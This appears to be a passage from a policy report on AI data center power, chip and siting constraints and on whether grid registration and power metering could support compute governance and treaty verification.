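Memory is harder to assess. The fast memory that AI chips need sits in the same package as the processor, so a shortage of either reduces the number of finished chips, and sales figures don't show which was short.

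Money was not yet the main limit on frontier compute in 2026. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June it had projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Nvidia has since lined up partners to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure. Companies that borrow to build depend on lenders, who can lose confidence much faster than a power shortage can be fixed.

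Labor affects all the other limits. The venture capital firm a16z calls the shortage of electricians a key bottleneck. Utilities need electricians for substations, and developers need them for on-site plants and data centers, so a company that avoids the grid queue by building its own plant still competes for the same workers.

Power is the most likely of these constraints to determine when a particular American site opens, but it is probably only slightly more likely than chips to limit total compute.

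### How much power will training runs need?

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's database of models to put the largest known run at just over 100 MW as of August 2026. That is about twenty times the power used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so power draw has grown by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. It would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year to reach 4 GW by the end of 2030, and 3.2 a year to reach 16 GW.

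The database probably misses some large runs, because companies publish little about their newest models. But electricity is unlikely to explain why known runs are so small, since Colossus 2 has about twelve times the IT power of the largest known run. Companies divide a site among experiments, training and serving users, and Colossus 2 is also shared by SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

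Forecasts of total demand seem more likely to be right. In July 2025 Anthropic predicted that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. The world had about 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, and US data centers of all kinds are adding about 21 GW in 2026.

The lower part of EPRI's range also remains possible if sites grow more slowly. If the largest site grew 1.5 times a year from Fairwater's planned 2,263 MW in May 2028, it would have about 6.6 GW of IT power at the end of 2030. A 4 GW run would fit but use more than half of that power. A 16 GW run would require linking several campuses unless growth returned to near its old rate.

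## Where will the largest training sites be built?

Companies put their largest training sites where they can get hundreds of megawatts soonest. Within the United States, this has led them to favor Texas, the Midwest and the South over Northern Virginia, the established data center hub. In the choice between countries, access to advanced chips matters more than electricity.

### What companies look for

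A site that trains models can be far from the people who will use them, and so can a site that answers users' requests. In an example from Epoch AI, a signal in optical fiber takes about 12.5 milliseconds to go from Texas to New York and about 50 to reach Tokyo, while a model needs about 10 seconds to write 1,000 words. A round trip across the Pacific would therefore add only about 1% to the wait.

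Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, estimate what other factors are worth. They model a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries over twelve years. In the US version, the site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and these changes would reduce that value:

| Change | Lost value |
|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | $550 million |
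| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| The state withdraws typical tax incentives | $338 million |
| The site opens three months late | $178 million |
| The US puts a 20% tariff on servers and buyers bear 60% of it | $172 million |

By these figures, a state's usual tax breaks offset about seven months of delay. If the cost of delay scales with size, a 1 GW site would lose $5.5 billion by opening a year late, slightly more than SemiAnalysis's $5 billion estimate for an on-site power plant.

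The paper's model probably overstates the cost of delay. It assumes that a new 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month, or $24 billion a year per gigawatt. Microsoft's contract with Nebius pays less than half that rate. At the lower rate, a year's delay might cost less than a doubling of electricity prices. Delay would still matter a great deal, but cheap power would matter more than the model implies.

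Gas and permits affect how soon a site can get power. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for the Abilene campus six days after the developer filed for it, according to Cleanview. A campus also needs a lot of land, preferably flat. Abilene covers 875 acres, and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is more than three times the size of Central Park.

### What powers the largest American sites

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa have 4 each. The five largest, in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia, account for 28% of the total power. The list is incomplete. Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held 44% of the world's AI compute.

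The table shows how some of the largest current and planned sites get their power. Its figures are IT power.

| Site | Running | Planned | Main supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW, early 2027 | Gas turbines across the border in Mississippi |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW, 2028 | Grid |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 824 MW | On-site gas and grid |
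| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | 1,022 MW, 2028 | Grid for some buildings, on-site gas for others |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW (July) | 2,263 MW, 2028 | Mainly natural gas |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | None | 2,064 MW, 2029 | Gas plants planned by the local utility |

Meta is finishing buildings at its two sites before it has the power to run them. Prometheus includes rows of weatherproof tents full of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, twelve tents in the northern part of the campus looked complete at the end of August 2026, but none was running. Epoch AI expected six of them to start by the end of November, when a 200 MW gas plant was due. The other six depend on a third plant scheduled for the third quarter of 2028, so they could sit idle for almost two years.

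Three of Hyperion's nine buildings were complete in September. The utility, Entergy, expects the first two gas plants, which total 1,508 MW, to be running by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* therefore expects the site to start operating then, with 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI had expected 3.7 million in January 2028. Hyperion could open earlier if Entergy can spare power from its existing plants, but for now a lack of electricity appears to be delaying it by more than a year.

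New Carlisle shows no such wait. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases its forecast for the next 14 buildings on how long earlier ones took to build.

### Northern Virginia and its rivals

Every site that Epoch AI names as a record-holder for computing capacity since August 2024 is in the Midwest or the South outside Virginia. The first was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Later ones included sites in Memphis, New Carlisle, the Atlanta area and New Albany, Ohio.

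A new gigawatt campus in Northern Virginia would join Dominion's long queue of data center customers waiting for power. Cloud companies may accept the wait because they benefit from being close to their customers' other systems and the region's internet connections. A training run benefits little from either, so its owner has less reason to wait.

Texas also has a long interconnection queue, and the governor's audit has delayed even the projects closest to approval. Its main advantage for AI companies is now gas, because developers can get air permits quickly and start operating on power they generate themselves. In Indiana and Louisiana, companies found utilities that could supply a gigawatt or were willing to build the capacity.

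### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data center construction were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to the list and notes that Black environmental organizers had fought these projects for years.

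A town's vote applies only within that town, and a developer can often move to the next one. Local opposition also tends to come late. Epoch AI reported in April that Lordstown, Ohio, had banned future data centers, but OpenAI's partners had already started on a site there. Opponents in Saline Township, Michigan, had not stopped construction of another OpenAI campus. Such bans probably raise the value of existing campuses that have room to grow, such as New Carlisle, where Amazon plans to nearly double its IT power.

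Statewide restrictions would matter more, above all in Texas. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how prominently Democratic candidates there campaigned on the issue. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, an exemption that the research group Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion. According to the Carnegie estimates, a year-long moratorium would hurt a developer more than losing tax breaks would.

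The best-known court cases, over xAI's turbines and Project Jupiter's generators, concern power plants rather than data centers. A campus that runs on grid power may be harder to challenge in court because it doesn't need a permit for its own large power plant.

### Europe's waits

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running its first chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates include projects that use on-site power and exclude early planning. The wait for a grid connection alone can be longer. It is about three years in Scotland and can be five or more in the rest of Britain. Germany's grid is so congested that some developers have reportedly gone to Belgium.

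Individual comparisons of build times can mislead because they count from different starting points. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast Abilene's first 147 MW, which took 13 months, with a 100 MW site in Mumbai that took six years from the purchase of the land. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates land clearing to the end of May 2024 and full operation of the first building to late September 2025, a span of 16 months that excludes the time spent buying the land.

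Europe's older data center hubs have also imposed limits. Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, and its grid operator stopped accepting most new ones around Dublin in about 2022. Amsterdam paused new data centers for a year in 2019, and the Dutch government restricted very large ones in 2022. Frankfurt confined new data centers to designated zones the same year. Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt grew, like Northern Virginia, by serving cloud customers and internet traffic. Their limits need not stop a training site, which could be built in Finland or on one of the ready-to-build sites France has identified for large AI data centers.

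Europe has few such sites so far. Its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site alone. In June 2025, the month Abilene received its first chips, the European Commission collected 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories". A year later, nobody had started to build one.

A shortage of spare power also limits how much AI compute Europe could host. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW, the top of its range for US AI power demand in late 2027, equals 5% of average electricity generation in the US, 50% in France and 90% in the UK. France and the UK could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 3.3 GW of facility power, would use about 5% of France's generation.

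### China has the power but lacks the chips

The same 30 GW would take only 2.5% of China's generation. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates China as ahead in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, from Reuters, contrasts China's cheap, plentiful electricity with the years American companies wait for new capacity.

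Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. In early November 2026, it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which was and still is the largest site by compute. Colossus 2 has since grown, so the share is now about 5.5%.

Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2. At that rate, Huawei would need about 3.1 GW of IT power at Horinger to match Colossus 2. China could probably supply that much electricity, but Huawei could not easily supply the chips. About 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are reportedly occupied, which is consistent with a chip shortage but also with weak demand. Horinger's planned expansion to 2028 would double its power and raise its compute by about 74%.

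Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over that period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

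Chinese chips also have weaker software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. That preference may be changing. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg's reporting on a site of about 1 GW in Ulanqab that could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. If it fills the site with Huawei chips at Horinger's efficiency, 1 GW of IT power would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Abilene has now.

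American companies have had the opposite problem. Fortune's *Is China about to win the AI race* (2025) reports that Microsoft had chips "sitting in inventory" because it could not find enough power for them.

### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the Carnegie model because projects there move fastest. Its best-known project is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that OpenAI and its partners announced for Abu Dhabi in 2025. Gulf governments can offer energy and capital, but the chips are American, so their plans also depend on the US government allowing the exports.

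The ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, which has disrupted Emirati ports that receive construction materials. Iran's military has also publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war, which delays construction by six months, would put returns in the UAE about 1.7% below those in the US. A prolonged war, with a year's delay and higher costs, would put them 7.8% below and drop the country to sixth place.

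The model assumes annual war insurance premiums of 0.5 to 1% of a site's capital cost, which may be too low. By one estimate cited in the same analysis, the price of $100 million of coverage in the Gulf rose to $5 million, or 5%. If that is an annual price, the model's premiums would insure only 10 to 20% of the site's capital cost.

### One training run across several sites

A company that can't find enough power in one place could train a single model across several. The hypothetical 10 GW run described earlier spans 23 sites near existing gas plants, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters. After each batch, the sites pass their results around a ring, and each sends its neighbor as much data as the whole model contains. At 16 bits per parameter, the exchange takes

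travel time + (parameters × 16 bits) ÷ bandwidth = 0.024 s + (72 × 10¹² × 16) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second) ≈ 0.22 s

The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the fiber would cost only about $290 million and the switches about $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the server racks about $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total.

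The exchanges would slow training by no more than 5%, but only because Epoch AI assumes a very large batch of 1.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text), a size it extrapolates from published research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. The hypothetical cluster would process a batch that small in less than 0.3 seconds, and the exchange could then lengthen the run by up to 80%. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but not below the 0.024 seconds the signal takes to travel.

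Epoch AI concludes that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt campuses before they turn to linked sites, and will prefer linked sites for clusters above 10 GW. A single campus can run any training method, including those that need far more communication than long-distance links allow. But utilities may prefer several smaller customers, because one that went bankrupt would be easier to replace.

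Two of Epoch AI's arguments for splitting training across linked sites are weaker than they look. Epoch writes that connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, but that is almost exactly the median for power plants of that size, so the figure probably comes from the queue for generators, not data centers. It also wrote in October 2025 that no planned AI data center would have more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but Texas has since approved 2.6 GW of engines for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus. Companies that can build that much of their own power have less need to split a training run.

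Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that joins the company's Fairwater sites so that they can train models together. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are about 700 miles apart, and Microsoft spread its sites over several regions to get enough power, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* put them at 369 MW and 636 MW in July 2026. Together they had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 had that month. Microsoft has therefore already assembled a cluster as large as any single site, though it has not published what runs across it.

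Google has a method that needs much less bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training across distant data centers without keeping every chip synchronized. According to NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training*, each group of chips works independently, so a failure in one doesn't stop the others. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That model is 6,000 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's scenario, so the test doesn't show whether the method works at the frontier.

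Companies may not need linked sites soon. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest training run two years later to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, half the eventual capacity of Fairwater in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) expected that site to be complete by September 2027, but completion is now expected in the second quarter of 2028. A run of that size in late 2027 would exceed the 1.8 million that Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2, so its owner might have to link sites or wait. But the largest known run in August 2026 drew only a little over 100 MW, which suggests that the need for linked sites is further off than the forecast implied.

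### How much of the map electricity explains

Within the United States, the location of the largest sites depends most on electricity and almost as much on state policy, which determines how fast a developer can get a gas plant approved or a utility can build one. Chips and capital have little effect on the choice of state, since a company can ship the same servers to Ohio or Texas and finance a site in either.

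Electricity explains much less of the difference between countries. The US had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the EU had less than 5%. In the Carnegie model, even a prolonged war would leave the UAE's returns only 7.8% below US returns, and a year's delay reduces a US site's value by about 5.5%. Gaps that small could decide a close choice between sites, but they can hardly explain a fifteenfold difference by themselves. The companies that buy most of the chips are American. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and the biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year. They know American utilities and regulators, and they need no export license for chips they use at home. China's position is due mainly to export controls and its limited chip manufacturing.

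Longer waits in the United States would test this explanation. With one more year of delay, the US ranks fifth in the Carnegie model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If companies then moved gigawatt sites to Canada or Finland, electricity would matter more to the choice of country than it now appears to. They might instead stay and link several smaller American sites, as Microsoft has done.

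## What does the grid offer compute governance?

Some researchers think governments could regulate advanced AI most practically through the hardware it runs on. This approach, called compute governance, uses control or knowledge of computing hardware to set and enforce rules on AI. Electricity records can help a regulator find large sites and estimate how much computing they could do, but they give little information about what those sites compute.

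### The case for governing AI through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases its case for governing AI through computing power on four features of AI hardware. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. A government can deny someone chips, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can measure computing power. And a few companies dominate key steps in making these chips, so rules for those companies affect nearly everyone who uses the chips. A government could use these features to track who is developing advanced AI and to influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

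Electricity mostly helps compute governance with detection and measurement. A developer asks for a grid connection years before the chips arrive, and a meter then records how much power the site uses.

The grid helps less with exclusion. A utility can cut off a whole site but not a single tenant or training run, and a site with diesel generators can keep computing for hours. Electricity also has no bottleneck like the one in chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, while roughly 3,000 utilities sell power in the United States, and a company that none of them will serve can generate its own with gas engines.

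### What outsiders can already see

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI finds chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, measures them and estimates the site's power capacity. It checks the result against permits and company statements, then estimates the computing capacity from the type of chip. In November 2025 its database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, and within a year that share had grown to 44%. A small research organization using public information can therefore locate almost half of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide.

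The estimates depend heavily on knowing which chips a site has. If Huawei's Horinger campus used chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Satellite images also show finished buildings better than they show working servers. Utility meter readings would have revealed that Epoch AI's early estimate for the Abilene campus was too high.

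Permits and connection requests give earlier warning. Anyone who read VoltaGrid's air permit for 620 engines could estimate the size of OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County before most of it had power. Load queue requests come even earlier, but many are duplicates or speculative, and the public usually sees only totals.

### A federal register of data centers

NERC plans to make the owners and operators of large data centers register with it. According to *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, the law firm Steptoe's analysis of the first draft, this is a big change because NERC has historically imposed duties almost entirely on companies that own or run power plants and transmission lines, not on their customers.

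The April 2026 draft covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kV or more, with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. NERC (2026) published a narrower version in August after a round of comments, covering sites with a total load of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. The definition of a site lists "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery" as a qualifying use. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the Texas utility CenterPoint, gives the figures behind the 50 MW threshold. Data centers are expected to reach 79.5 GW by the end of 2027, and the register would cover 86% of that, compared with 80% under the 75 MW threshold that Texas uses.

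Registered companies would have to follow NERC's new standards for computational loads. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, describes the August drafts. Owners would tell grid planners how much of a site is computing equipment and what they expect to use it for, and would update this at least every 13 months. They would also have to obey grid operators' instructions and install recorders that capture what the site does during a fault.

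Under the drafts, companies would not have to report the number or type of chips, the names of tenants, or anything about the models they train. A company could probably describe its expected use in a phrase such as "AI training". The information would go to grid planners and operators, and the drafts give no role to any agency that oversees AI. NERC also treats much of what companies send it as confidential. For example, it must anonymize its report to FERC on the responses to its May alert.

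Patel (2026) reports in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* that the standards went to NERC's board after the October ballot. NERC's proposal to FERC followed in November. FERC expects the registration criteria by December 31, and Brinckman estimated that FERC would approve them in early 2027. As of early December 2026, no data center has had to register under these rules.

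### What a 50 MW site could train

Several AI laws apply above a certain amount of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. The computing a site can do is

operations = H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ per second × utilization × seconds

Each H100-equivalent at Colossus 1 uses about 1.4 kW of IT power, so 50 MW would run about 36,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, just over the threshold in the two state laws.

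That calculation is slightly too generous, because NERC's 50 MW is the whole site's load. At Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3, only 38 MW would reach the computing equipment. The table corrects for this and adds newer chips. The last row assumes that efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year.

| Chips at a 50 MW site | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
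| As at Colossus 1, early 2025 | 28,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 104 |
| As at Colossus 2, late 2026 | 46,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 63 |
| Late 2028, if the trend holds | 90,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 32 |

With current chips, a 50 MW site, the smallest that would register with NERC, could exceed the California and New York training-compute threshold in about two months and the EU's in less than a week. NERC chose 50 MW for reasons unrelated to AI law, but its register would include nearly every grid-connected site that could train a frontier model quickly.

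Smaller sites could pass the thresholds too, since about 35 MW is enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and 3.5 MW is enough for 10²⁵. The legal thresholds also cover all the operations that go into one model, wherever they happen, while NERC counts megawatts at one location. The registry would include ordinary cloud services and cryptocurrency mines, so much of the registered load would be unrelated to frontier AI.

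Meter readings are better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. Even if current chips ran at peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 30 gigawatt-hours. A site that used less than that in a year can't have done the run alone, but higher use could come from either training a model or answering users' questions.

### Could a grid connection carry safety conditions?

FERC and NERC are poorly placed to demand proof that an AI developer has a safety plan, or would accept inspections, before its data center can draw power. The July order that set NERC's deadline, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), relies on section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) notes that section 215 covers users of the grid as well as its owners and operators, so it can reach data centers.

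But the Act defines a reliability standard as a requirement for the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid. That definition covers protection from cyberattacks, but a rule about a model's behavior would be hard to fit into it. FERC justified its order by citing disturbances that computational loads had caused or worsened. It has no comparable evidence that an unsafe model destabilizes the grid.

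FERC's authority over transmission service also has limits. In July 2026 PJM proposed a registry of large users whose power it could cut in a shortage (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). PJM filed a plan the next month, and FERC rejected most of it, partly for intruding on state authority. Using FERC's authority to govern AI compute would probably be harder to justify, since PJM's plan at least concerned electricity.

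State legislatures have more freedom than utility commissions to set conditions for connecting to the grid. Texas already requires large customers to disclose duplicate connection requests and accept emergency power cuts, and its legislature could try to add a condition about AI. A state utility commission would struggle to do this alone, because its job is to regulate rates and service, and it would have to justify treating one kind of customer differently.

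The condition might also bind the wrong company. Vantage owns OpenAI's Shackelford County campus, for example, so the utility's customer there would probably be Vantage, which has no say over how OpenAI's models behave.

Reliability regulators would have practical reasons to refuse, too. Their staff are power engineers. They also need companies to be frank about equipment settings, and companies would be less frank if the same forms could get them into trouble over AI. Strict conditions would give developers another reason to generate their own power.

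Fines would be a weak deterrent even where the law allowed them. Steptoe estimates that a data center company responsible for an event like Virginia's 1,500 MW loss in 2024 would face a $17.5 million penalty under FERC's guidelines. A 1 GW site with $8 billion in annual revenue would bring in that much revenue in about 19 hours.

Governments could offer developers faster approval instead of threatening to refuse them a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster reviews for data centers that meet conditions such as using clean energy or paying for grid improvements. They argue that governments able to shorten approvals can ask for a lot in return. Because even a three-month delay is very costly in their model, a developer would probably accept a safety audit to avoid one. This doesn't work if the delay comes from something the government doesn't control, such as a late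 transformer delivery.

### Using power to verify an agreement

Proposals for international limits on AI training often include power monitoring as one of several checks. Each country would declare its large data centers, and the others would compare the declarations with satellite images, grid data and perhaps meter readings. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger suggests that some of this checking is possible without the host country's cooperation.

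Critics object that power use doesn't show what a site is computing. Training is a partial exception, because its power swings, captured by a fast recorder at the site's main transformer, might distinguish it from answering users' requests. NERC's draft standards would put recorders there. But utilities want sites to smooth out those swings with batteries or filler work, which would hide the pattern. An inspector couldn't easily tell a company concealing a training run from one following the grid's rules.

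Other objections concern sites that a register or a meter would miss:

- **Off-grid sites.** NERC's draft covers only sites connected to the high-voltage grid. Meta's El Paso data center would probably not have to register during its off-grid years. It is still easy to find, because its hundreds of gas engines need permits and a pipeline.
- **Divided training runs.** Ten sites of 40 MW would each fall below NERC's threshold, but together they would have nearly four times the power of the largest known training run. However, nobody has shown that ordinary links between sites are enough to train a frontier model.
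- **Efficiency.** If chips improve by 40% a year and better algorithms halve the operations a model needs, the power required falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. A run that needs 50 MW today would need about 2.3 MW in three years, no more than many ordinary buildings use.

A government could falsify its grid data or refuse to allow meters at military sites. Supporters of power monitoring reply that it only has to make cheating slow and expensive, and that inspections and chip tracking would cover some of the gaps. This argument is convincing for gigawatt campuses, which take years to build and are visible from space, but much less so for training runs near the legal thresholds, which a few megawatts can already power.

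### Do slow connections buy time?

Some people who worry about the pace of AI might welcome the wait for power, since it could give researchers and lawmakers more time to prepare. In the earlier illustration of slower growth in power, the largest site was a little over a year behind its trend after three years.

The interconnection queue is a crude way to slow AI down. It delays careful and careless developers alike, as well as safety researchers who need chips, and it doesn't direct anyone's effort toward safety. It also slows the growth of the largest single site more than the growth of total compute. When delayed transformers arrive, companies could plug in stockpiled chips all at once, so compute might jump after a period of slow growth.

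Delays could also move data centers abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry about this because they think the countries that host AI infrastructure will shape how people use and control AI. They add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of accidents. They want democracies to keep their lead, but they don't want the whole industry to speed up.

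Judging by their own rankings, moving abroad wouldn't always mean weaker rules. Finland, one of the countries that overtake the United States if US projects take a year longer, applies the EU's AI Act, whose compute threshold is a tenth of California's. A move to the Emirates or India is more likely to mean lighter regulation.

Some rules would still apply to a developer that moved its training abroad. The EU's law covers models sold in Europe wherever companies train them, and California's applies to developers rather than data centers. American regulators could no longer inspect the site or cut its power, though the US government would still control exports of the chips.

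xAI put the turbines for its Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi, which is the clearest sign so far of a developer benefiting from a more lenient regulator. The rules at issue concerned air pollution, not AI.
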